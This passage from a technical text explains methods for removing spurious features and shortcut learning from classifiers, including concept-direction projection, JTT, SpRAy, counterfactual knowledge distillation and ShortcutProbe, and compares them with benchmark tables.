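Instead of giving the spurious feature less weight at the end, a method can remove it from the network's internal activations. P-ClArC does this with a concept direction. The developer takes examples of one class, some with a watermark and some without, and records the activations at a chosen layer. Delzer and Bender recommend the following formula for the direction v:

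v = covariance of the activations with the watermark label / variance of the label

For a label that is either 0 or 1, this equals the average activation with the watermark minus the average without it. Both averages come from a single class because the watermark is correlated with the core feature across classes, so a comparison between classes would mix the two.

After scaling v to a length of one, P-ClArC replaces each activation vector a with

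a′ = a − (a·v)v + (z·v)v

Here z is the average activation of examples without the watermark. The second term removes the component of a along v, and the third replaces it with that of z. For example, if v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and z = (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). All inputs now have the same value along the watermark direction, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart.

P-ClArC assumes that a single direction captures the spurious feature and that the core feature is roughly at right angles to it. If the two overlap, the projection also removes useful information. The projection applies to every class, which can do harm when a feature is spurious for one class but relevant to another. For example, mountains are spurious for the ibex but part of a volcano. The developer also has to choose the layer, and Tsoy and Konstantinov's results suggest that the best choice will vary.

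P-ClArC can work without retraining when the watermark occurs in only one class, because the network usually already classifies images without the watermark correctly. When both classes contain watermarks, the fixed value may push the network towards one class. The developer then has to retrain the layers after the projection and keep the earlier layers frozen, because otherwise the network could learn to represent the watermark along a different direction.

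RR-ClArC keeps the activations as they are and adds a penalty to the training error:

total error = prediction error + λ × (gradient of the output with respect to a · v)²

The penalty measures how much the output would change if the activations moved slightly in the watermark direction. RR-ClArC applies the idea of RRR to a concept instead of a set of pixels, so it can handle features such as gender. The developer can also exempt some classes from the correction. However, the method relies on an accurate direction, and, as in RRR, its gradient describes only small changes.

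### Making the spurious feature unpredictable

Adversarial training does not need a concept direction. Two classifiers share the same features, and in an X-ray task one predicts the diagnosis and the other the patient's sex. The sex classifier learns to predict as well as it can, while the shared layers change to minimise

diagnosis error − λ × sex error

Because of the minus sign, training favours features from which sex is hard to predict. In practice, a gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the sex classifier's gradients before they reach the shared layers. The method relies on this classifier to detect any remaining information about sex, which a weak classifier may miss.

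The splitting methods mentioned earlier add a penalty on the dependence between the part of the features reserved for the diagnosis, z₁, and the part reserved for sex, z₂:

total error = average of the diagnosis and sex errors + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

Müller and Berens compared three choices of D:

- Distance correlation compares every pair of images in a batch. It is high when pairs that lie far apart in z₁ also tend to lie far apart in z₂. If A and B contain these distances after centring, the distance covariance is dCov(z₁, z₂) = √(Σ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / N²) for N images, and D = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √(dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂)). With unlimited data, it is zero only when the two parts are independent.
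- Mutual information measures how far the joint distribution of z₁ and z₂ is from what it would be if they were independent. MINE estimates it with an extra network T, which learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to pairs whose parts come from different images. The estimate is the largest value T can find for (average T on real pairs) − log(average of exp(T) on mixed pairs).
- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the two distributions with a similarity function k: D = average k within z₁ + average k within z₂ − 2 × average k between them. It is zero when the distributions are identical.

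MMD is an odd choice for this purpose, because two variables can have the same distribution without being independent. If z₁ and z₂ were copies of each other, the MMD penalty would be about zero even though each would fully determine the other. Distance correlation and mutual information would both be high.

When the training data is strongly biased, all of these penalties conflict with accurate diagnosis. If sex matches the diagnosis in 95% of images, any features that predict the diagnosis perfectly also predict sex with 95% accuracy, so the network can't make sex unpredictable without getting worse at the diagnosis. Rebalancing the groups removes the conflict, because a perfect diagnosis then predicts sex no better than chance.

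### Combining the penalties with rebalancing

The medical benchmark by Müller and Berens allows a check of this reasoning because it tested every penalty with and without rebalancing. It used chest X-rays from CheXpert, digits from Morpho-MNIST, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. In Morpho-MNIST, the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the spurious feature is whether the strokes are thin or thick. In the OCT scans, the task is to detect drusen, which are deposits beneath the retina, and the spurious feature is a filter that imitates scanner noise.

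In each training set, the spurious feature matched the class in 95% of images. Müller and Berens trained each method five times on different splits of the data and picked the version with the lowest validation error. The table shows AUROC on test sets with the correlation reversed, first without and then with rebalancing.

| Penalty | Digits | Digits, rebalanced | X-rays | X-rays, rebalanced | OCT | OCT, rebalanced |
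|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 97% | 46% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Adversarial | 96% | 96% | 64% | 72% | 93% | 92% |
| Distance correlation | 92% | 98% | 49% | 85% | 88% | 98% |
| MINE | 98% | 97% | 85% | 84% | 97% | 97% |
| MMD | 91% | 97% | 49% | 77% | 82% | 93% |

Distance correlation fits the explanation well. It barely improved the X-ray network on its own, but it matched the best methods once rebalancing had removed the conflict. MINE does not fit, since it did just as well without rebalancing. Rebalancing helped adversarial training only on X-rays, where the combination still did much worse than rebalancing alone.

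Müller and Berens's evidence for adding distance correlation to rebalancing comes mostly from the OCT scans, where the combination scored 98% with almost no variation between runs, while rebalancing alone scored 90% with a standard deviation of 9 points. The advantage was one point on the digits and one on the X-rays, where the standard deviations were 4 and 5 points. No other penalty combined with rebalancing beat rebalancing alone in all three tasks. MINE without rebalancing did, but by only one point on the digits and the X-rays. For X-rays like these, rebalancing alone would have been about as good.

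Combining rebalancing with adversarial training did leave less information about the spurious feature in the features used for the task. On balanced test images, a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted stroke thickness from the part reserved for the digit with 84% accuracy after rebalancing alone, but only 52% after the combination. For the OCT filter, the figures were 80% and 55%. After adversarial training without rebalancing, the same kind of classifier still predicted the spurious feature with 59% to 76% accuracy across the three datasets, so adversarial training alone had not removed all of the information.

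MMD with rebalancing left more information about the spurious feature than ordinary training did (98% against 80% for stroke thickness, and 96% against 84% for the OCT filter). Müller and Berens suggest that MMD may be too sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that it rewards similar distributions instead of independence. The digit network still scored 97% on the reversed test set, so its final layer evidently made little use of the stroke thickness information in its features.

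Which methods performed well depended on how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the class. On the digits, corrections made little difference until the feature matched the class in more than 85% of examples. At 98%, the best methods gained 25 to 30 points over ordinary training, while distance correlation or MMD alone gained about 10. On the OCT scans, gains began at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%, though adversarial training was competitive only up to 95%. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Comparing methods at a single correlation strength can therefore miss where a method fails.

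MINE takes much longer than the other methods because it trains its estimator on several more batches after each update of the main network. It took 501 minutes on the digits, 52 on the X-rays and 76 on the OCT scans. Distance correlation with rebalancing took 3, 3 and 10 minutes on the same datasets, and rebalancing alone took 1, 2 and 6. The short running time makes the combination a reasonable first choice among the splitting methods, although Müller and Berens tested only very small representations, with two numbers for each part, and one spurious feature at a time.

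### Choosing which feature to label

In the cases so far, the developer knew which feature was spurious. In practice, a developer often notices only that a model does worse for some group of people, and the cause may be something other than the trait that defines the group. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model relied on chest drains and the wires of heart monitors, which were not equally common in men and women.

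Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, the task is again to detect pleural effusion, but the spurious feature is a pacemaker, which matches the diagnosis in 95% of images of one sex and 80% of images of the other. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy differed by 11.6 points between the sexes on validation images with the same bias, so a developer would naturally try to balance the data by sex.

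Resampling to balance the combinations of sex and diagnosis cannot work here. Each sex makes up half the data, and half the patients of each sex have the condition, so 1,000 images would already contain 250 of each combination. Resampling would therefore leave the images in which the pacemaker is a misleading cue just as rare.

The other datasets, of coloured digits, celebrity photographs and online comments, had the same structure. Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using Group DRO, resampling and two methods that change the network. One of these gives each group its own final layer, and the other aligns the features of different groups within each class. Grouping by class and the true spurious feature raised AUROC on unbiased test data by more than 10 points in some cases. Grouping by the other attribute, such as sex, lowered it in 10 of 16 experiments, and random grouping usually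 lowered it too.

Using the right groups also improved fairness more, both between the sexes and between the corresponding groups in the other datasets. The table gives the average results for Group DRO and resampling.

| Groups used for the correction (X-ray example) | Lowest accuracy for either sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Sex | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
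| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Pacemaker, sex and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences among the first three rows are too small to matter, given standard deviations of 1.6 to 2.5 points in accuracy. The improvement from including the pacemaker is much larger. Balancing by sex as well makes sense because four in five of the images that break the correlation are of one sex, and balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis alone does not correct this.

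Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by calculating how close each grouping could bring the biased training data to the unbiased test data, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closer the match, the higher the AUROC, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 across the datasets and the two methods. This calculation requires the unbiased distribution, which developers rarely know, but they can still check whether balancing a set of groups would make the misleading examples more common before doing it.

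A developer who suspects that several features are spurious can split the data by all of them at little risk, as long as the groups don't become too small. Dividing correct groups further, even at random, made no significant difference. Performance declined once more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but Group DRO and resampling still beat ordinary training when half were wrong.

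## Correcting a model without labels for the spurious feature

A developer who suspects a shortcut but has no group labels can try to infer which training examples belong to the minority groups, then give those examples more weight. The developer can also generate new examples that contradict the shortcut. Both approaches still require some knowledge of what the right answer depends on, and that knowledge often comes from a step that isn't counted as labelling.

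### Treating a first model's errors as minority examples

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, guess the minority examples from the errors of a partly trained network. A network that has so far learned only the background will misclassify a waterbird on land, so its errors should include many minority examples. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

1. Train a network normally, but stop before it can memorise the exceptions.
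2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies. These form the error set.
3. Build a new training set that repeats each example in the error set several times and includes every other example once.
4. Train a second network normally on the new set.

On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when its first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range.

Two measures describe how good the guesses are. Recall is the share of the worst group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, measured a recall of 78.6% and a precision of 24.1% for JTT on the Waterbirds training set, using a network pretrained on captioned images. The worst group, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, so the percentages translate as follows:

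- The error set contains 0.786 × 56 = 44 of these images and misses 12.
- It has about 44 / 0.241 = 183 images in total, so about 139 come from other groups.
- If step 3 repeats each of the 183 images 20 times, the training set grows from 4,795 images to 8,272. Waterbirds on land then account for 44 × 20 + 12 = 892 of them, or 10.8% instead of 1.2%.

A perfect guess would have raised their share to 19.1%. JTT achieves about half of that increase, even though three quarters of the error set comes from other groups.

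Some of those other images are useful too. Liu and colleagues measured a recall of 87.5% and a precision of 19.1% with their own network, which works out to an error set of about 256 images. Roughly 50 were waterbirds on land, and another 70 were landbirds on water, which also contradict the shortcut. Most of the rest, about 135, were waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suspect that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images.

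Leaving the waterbirds on water out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of JTT's benefit on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from balancing the classes, which has little to do with backgrounds. Which images represent each group in the error set hardly matters, since accuracy fell by only 0.7 points when Liu and colleagues swapped every image for a random one from the same group.

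"Just Train Twice" also tests its method, JTT, on three other tasks. One is CivilComments, in which a model decides whether an online comment is toxic and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group.

| | Waterbirds | Hair colour | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group's share of the training set | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Worst group's share of the error set | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
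| Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Worst-group accuracy, Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT closed most of the gap to Group DRO on the image tasks but only about half of it on MultiNLI, where its guesses were poorest. It nearly matched Group DRO on CivilComments, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that simply balancing the classes does about as well there.

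Later methods mostly try to improve the guesses. Zhu and colleagues remove the information that matches the class names from the image features before training the first classifier, which forces it to rely on what remains, such as the background. This raised precision to 44.3% and slightly increased recall, to 80.4%, so only about 57 images in the error set came from other groups. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses a helper network trained for one epoch on the hair-colour task, and treats its predictions as guesses about gender. These methods assume that networks learn the shortcut before the core feature, and they can fail when the spurious feature is slow to learn. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) tries to avoid that assumption by looking for examples scattered in the network's feature space, and reports gains in worst-group accuracy of more than 20% over ordinary training.

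### Clustering attribution maps

Errors can suggest which examples are unusual, but not why. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, groups images by the features the model seems to use:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image in a class. SpRAy normally uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and passes it back through the layers. Each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the pixel scores add up to the output.
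2. Shrink the maps and calculate how similar each pair is, for example as exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Link each map only to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use the eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links to give each map a few coordinates, so that closely linked maps lie near each other.
4. Divide the points into clusters with a standard algorithm, or plot them in two dimensions and look for clusters by eye.
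5. Have a person examine the images in each cluster and name the feature that the model is using.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten zeros, half of them red and half white. The maps form two clusters, one where the network relies on colour and one where it relies on shape. Once a person recognises the first cluster as "colour", every image in it gets that label, and the developer can use the labels for Group DRO, DFR or ClArC.

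Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier that recognised horses in photographs. SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, a photographer's source tag in portrait images, and a source tag in landscape images. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Removing the tag made the classifier much less confident, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". SpRAy also revealed the edge artefact in aeroplane photographs mentioned earlier, which the researchers had missed when checking the maps for all 20 classes by hand.

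"Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn" says that SpRAy summarised the horse classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", although it calls the method semi-automated. The clustering is automatic, but a person still has to interpret the clusters, which requires knowing that a source tag has nothing to do with horses and deciding whether a hurdle counts as legitimate evidence.

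The cluster names are also imperfect group labels, because they record what the model used rather than what the image contains. If a horse photograph has a tag but the classifier relied on the horse, SpRAy will probably put it in the wrong group. Delzer and Bender had to try many layers, clustering algorithms and other settings to get usable clusters, and on several tasks they got none. They doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut would have found the same clusters.

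### Generating examples that contradict the shortcut

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) create the missing examples instead of looking for them. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs a trained classifier (the student), an image generator and a teacher who can recognise the true class.

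Suppose the student has learned to recognise smiling faces mainly by a watermark that is usually bolder on the smiling ones. One image goes through the loop like this:

1. The student sees a photograph of an unsmiling woman with a faint watermark and correctly answers "not smiling".
2. The generator alters the photograph gradually until the student answers "smiling". Because the student relies on the watermark, the easiest change is to make the watermark bolder and leave the face alone.
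3. The teacher compares the two photographs. The woman still isn't smiling, so this is a false counterfactual: the student's answer changed but the true class did not.
4. The altered photograph joins the training data with the label "not smiling". It shows an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare in the original data.
5. After the other images have gone through the same steps, the student trains again on the enlarged dataset. The whole loop can then repeat.

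If the generator had made the woman smile, the result would have been a true counterfactual. Bender and colleagues' description adds true counterfactuals to the training data with the new label, but their pseudocode leaves them out. Delzer and Bender discard them because they tend to fall into groups that are already large. This tendency makes sense for a student that relies almost entirely on the watermark. A new smile alone wouldn't change the student's answer, so an alteration that does change it usually makes the watermark bolder too, and smiling faces with bold watermarks are already common.

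The developer also has to decide when to stop. Validation accuracy is a poor guide if the validation images contain the same shortcut, so Bender and colleagues use feedback accuracy:

feedback accuracy = counterfactuals the teacher accepts as true / all counterfactuals generated from the validation images

If the generator produces 200 counterfactuals and the teacher accepts 30, feedback accuracy is 15%. If the teacher accepts 170 of 200 after retraining, accuracy rises to 85%, which suggests that changing the student's answer now usually requires changing the face. But the measure covers only features that the generator can alter and the teacher can judge, so a student could score highly while still using a texture that the generator never changes.

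Counterfactuals can reveal some shortcuts that attribution maps can't show clearly, such as size. One of the five tasks in the paper is to tell growing follicles in rat ovaries from primordial (immature) ones. The core feature is the arrangement of the surrounding cells, and the spurious feature is the follicle's size, which matches the class in 82% of the images. A map that highlights the whole follicle doesn't show whether the network relies on the cells or the size. Before correction, the generator changed the student's answer by resizing the follicle; after correction, it altered the cells instead.

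### CFKD's results and its teacher

Bender and colleagues compared CFKD with five other methods on Squares, smiling faces, hair colour, follicles and Camelyon17. In Camelyon17, a network is trained to detect cancer in tissue images, and the spurious feature is a tint that depends on the hospital. Every task except follicles used 1,000 images and a correlation of 0.96 between the spurious feature and the class, so the two matched in 98% of images.

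| Average group accuracy | Before correction | Random changes by a generator | Group DRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Hair colour | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
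| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD scored highest on every task except Camelyon17. Its lead was large on Squares and smiling faces but only 1.6 points on hair colour, and the table does not include variation between runs. Delzer and Bender report the same five CFKD scores in their later trial, so that trial does not independently confirm the results.

The gains depended on the teacher's answers, not just on having more images. Random changes made with the same kind of generator helped much less. On a version of Squares with a weaker correlation, a teacher who accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random lowered the student's accuracy to chance, while a human teacher raised it. The gains also depended on the generator. An older one, ACE, worked almost as well on smiling faces (79.4%) but produced no improvement on Squares or Camelyon17.

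In the main comparison, however, Bender and colleagues used a second network as the teacher, trained on a larger dataset without the spurious correlation. This teacher could already do the task without the shortcut, so a developer who had it could use it in place of the student. It could also judge any number of new images. These advantages weaken their argument that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the methods that use group labels received perfect ones. The results therefore show how well CFKD passes on a reliable judge's knowledge, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform with a tired or uncertain human.

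CFKD also improved accuracy when the spurious feature had no correlation with the class. Bender and colleagues suggest that the teacher passed on knowledge about other, unknown spurious features. It may also have passed on better knowledge of the core feature, since it had trained on more data. Some of the gain in the table is therefore probably unrelated to the known shortcut.

CFKD's clearest advantage is that, unlike DFR and RR-ClArC, it still works when the training data contain no minority examples at all.

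### Looking for the shortcut in the network's features

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for shortcuts in a network's features without needing anyone to name them. If a network classifies both a waterbird on water and a landbird on water as waterbirds, the features that the two images share probably don't represent the type of bird.

ShortcutProbe takes held-out images and learns a small set of directions, the columns of a matrix A. It projects each image's feature vector v onto them:

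s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

Training chooses A so that the final layer gives the same answer from s alone for images of different classes that the network had put in the same class. The vector s should then contain the shortcut. With the earlier layers fixed, ShortcutProbe retrains the final layer to minimise

λ × (error on the full features) / (error on s)

The ratio is small when the full features lead to the right answer and the suspected shortcut does not.

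Zheng and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the worst-performing class, which can be measured without group labels. They compared ShortcutProbe with ordinary training and with a version of DFR that used class labels in place of group labels.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | Hair colour | CheXpert | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
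| DFR with class labels | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 76.6% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 79.9% |

The Waterbirds result is weak evidence for the method. Both corrections retrain the model on half of the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced, so they benefit indirectly from the background labels. DFR with class labels did just as well. The hair-colour result is more convincing because those photographs were not balanced by gender.

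On the CheXpert X-rays, ShortcutProbe still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced its learned directions with random ones. Some of its benefit may therefore come from constraining the final layer in general rather than from finding the shortcut. CDEP similarly improved accuracy with meaningless masks.

Another way to separate features is to use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations using many more units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Each unit is then more likely to represent a single recognisable feature. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, calculate how strongly each unit's activity correlates with the spurious feature. They set the most correlated 1% of units to zero, convert the result back into ordinary activations and pass it to the unchanged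 final layer.

With 25 labelled images per group, the method raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on the skin lesion images from 33.5% to 74.9%, while DFR lowered it to 20.6%. On Waterbirds, the method raised it from 67.9% to 83.3%, compared with 78.4% for DFR. With 200 labelled images per group, DFR nearly matched the method on both tasks. The method did much worse with AlexNet, an older network. On Waterbirds with 25 labels per group, it reached only 41.2%, compared with 58.4% for DFR, perhaps because AlexNet's features mix the bird and the background more.

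This method uses labels for the spurious feature, but they can all come from one class. With only benign lesions labelled, the ResNet-50 still reached 74.3%. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also selects units by comparing images with and without the spurious feature, so sparse autoencoders reduce the need for labels but haven't removed it.

### Hidden supervision

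JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used them on the validation set to choose when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they chose these settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on hair colour. Both of these lower scores are below those of ordinary training with settings chosen using group labels.

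*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) measures this drop in performance with the Price of Unawareness, a method's score with validation labels divided by its score without them. For JTT, the ratio is 1.4 on Waterbirds and 2.0 on hair colour.

*Position* (2026) argues more broadly that methods described as using unlabelled images often rely on human choices in data collection, pretraining and evaluation, and proposes that researchers disclose these choices in a checklist. For the methods in this section, it also matters whether the person supplying the knowledge has to know about the shortcut beforehand.

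| Method | What someone still has to supply | Must they already know the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| JTT | Group labels for the validation set | Yes |
| SpRAy | Names for the clusters | No, but they must recognise it when they see it |
| CFKD | A judgement of the true class for each altered image | No |
| ShortcutProbe | Held-out images that include enough exceptions | No |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some images labelled for the spurious feature | Yes |

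CFKD requires the least prior knowledge but may take the most work. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, which would require 4,000 judgements from a human teacher. Someone who already knew about the watermark could label all the original images with 1,000 judgements. CFKD is therefore most useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is, or when the data contain no exceptions to label.

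If the developer knows the spurious feature, labelling it in a small validation set may be enough. JTT reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on only 119 labelled images, although it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But those images came from the balanced validation set. A random sample of 119 training images would contain only one or two waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group. The hair-colour photographs are a more realistic test. JTT reached 82.2% on them with 993 labelled images, which would include about nine blond men if blond men were as rare there as in the training set.

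## Comparing the methods when minority examples are scarce

Even the smallest groups in Waterbirds and the hair-colour task have at least dozens of training images, but a hospital with few scans may have fewer than ten that contradict a shortcut. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods with minority examples this scarce. DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use group labels, while CFKD uses a teacher to judge generated images.

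### Five datasets in nine versions

The datasets are Squares, smiling faces with a watermark, hair colour, Camelyon17 (tissue images with a tint that depends on the hospital) and follicles. Delzer and Bender drew two samples of 1,000 images from each of the first four. The symmetric sample has groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, as in the earlier example. Only one class is skewed in the asymmetric sample, which has groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. A rule that uses only the spurious feature is right at most 74% of the time on the asymmetric sample, compared with 98% on the symmetric one.

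The comparison used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which left 8 training images and 2 validation images in each minority group. The follicle collection was too small to resample, so it kept all 1,507 images and the natural correlation. Its smallest group had 93 training images.

Most of the test sets are much larger, with 400 images per group for Squares, 1,700 for Camelyon17 and 4,850 for smiling faces. But the follicles test set has only about 150 images in total.

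For each version, Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 from random weights and kept the epoch with the highest overall validation accuracy. They then used each method to correct that network. They chose each method's settings by average group accuracy on the validation images, except for CFKD, where they used feedback accuracy because it needs no group labels.

### Scores with correct group labels

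The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Average group accuracy | Before correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | **94.5%** | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | **92.4%** | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 51.3% | **79.6%** | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 59.4% | **86.6%** | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
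| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7% | **79.1%** | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2% | **87.2%** | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | **81.3%** | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | **81.8%** |
| Follicles | 72.5% | **83.9%** | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

| Worst-group accuracy | Before correction | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
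|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | **88.3%** | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | **81.0%** | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 7.3% | **51.2%** | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling faces, asymmetric | 1.0% | **84.4%** | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | **55.8%** | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
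| Hair colour, asymmetric | 40.6% | **67.9%** | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | **68.7%** | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | **75.6%** | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | **70.8%** |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine versions. It gained an average of 19 points across all nine, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR. Its lead was much smaller in worst-group accuracy, where CFKD averaged 63% and came first in four versions, while RR-ClArC averaged 61% and came first in three.

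DFR had almost no effect on symmetric Squares because its balanced set contained only 32 training images, eight per group, and the network had already memorised all of them. On follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained ten points.

Delzer and Bender also suggest that retraining the final layer may not be enough when the features are as simple as brightness. Their CFKD result is evidence against this, because they retrained only the final layer for CFKD too, and the same network reached 94.5%. The earlier layers evidently supplied usable features, and DFR lacked images that the network had not memorised.

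Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on symmetric Squares from 1.8% to 50.3%, but average accuracy on the two majority groups fell from nearly 100% to at most about 72%. That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. The 72% limit follows from the overall average of 61.3% and the fact that no group scored below 50.3%.

CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17. Average group accuracy did not change, but worst-group accuracy fell by six points. Delzer and Bender inspected the generated tissue images and tried several other settings without finding the cause. The images seemed plausible to them, but judging whether an image shows cancer takes expert knowledge.

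The methods also differ in how much computation they need. P-ClArC needed seconds to compute its concept direction and usually a minute or two of further training. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, and Group DRO sometimes more than 1,000, although no Group DRO run took over two hours on these small datasets. CFKD needed the most computation because it has to generate thousands of images.

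### Scores with labels from SpRAy

In practice, the spurious feature may not be labelled. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the trial with labels from SpRAy, which groups images with similar attribution maps. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. Even then, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine versions.

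| | True size of each minority group | Images SpRAy put in it | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |

The worst case was the group of unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. SpRAy assigned 30 photographs to this group, but only 6 (20%) belonged there. It also missed 4 of the group's 10 photographs. One of the main examples SpRAy's developers used was a photographer's tag that was either present or absent, whereas here every photograph has a watermark and only its boldness varies.

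Camelyon17 looks better in the table than it was. In the class without a skew, SpRAy got the hospital right for only about two thirds of the images, where guessing would get half. On follicles, 63% and 76% of the labels were correct in the two smaller groups. (Delzer and Bender list different follicle counts in two places, so these percentages are less certain.)

Label accuracy measures only whether SpRAy finds the spurious feature that the experimenters had in mind, so some of its failures may have been discoveries of other spurious features. In symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which were in one class. In the hair-colour task, it often grouped photographs by background colour. A developer who did not know about the black bars might have been glad to find them, but Delzer and Bender could not test a correction for the bars because nobody had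 labelled them.

The next table gives average group accuracy with SpRAy labels, followed by the change in points from the run with correct labels.

| | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 86.8% (+7.2) | 76.1% (−2.5) | 64.2% (+2.9) | 52.1% (0.0) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 90.4% (−2.0) | 76.2% (−9.0) | 76.8% (−0.3) | 68.8% (−5.1) |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | 57.0% (−11.7) | 64.6% (−1.3) | 59.6% (+3.3) | 54.0% (−3.5) |
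| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.8% (+0.7) | 76.5% (−5.0) | 77.0% (−4.0) | 77.5% (−4.3) |
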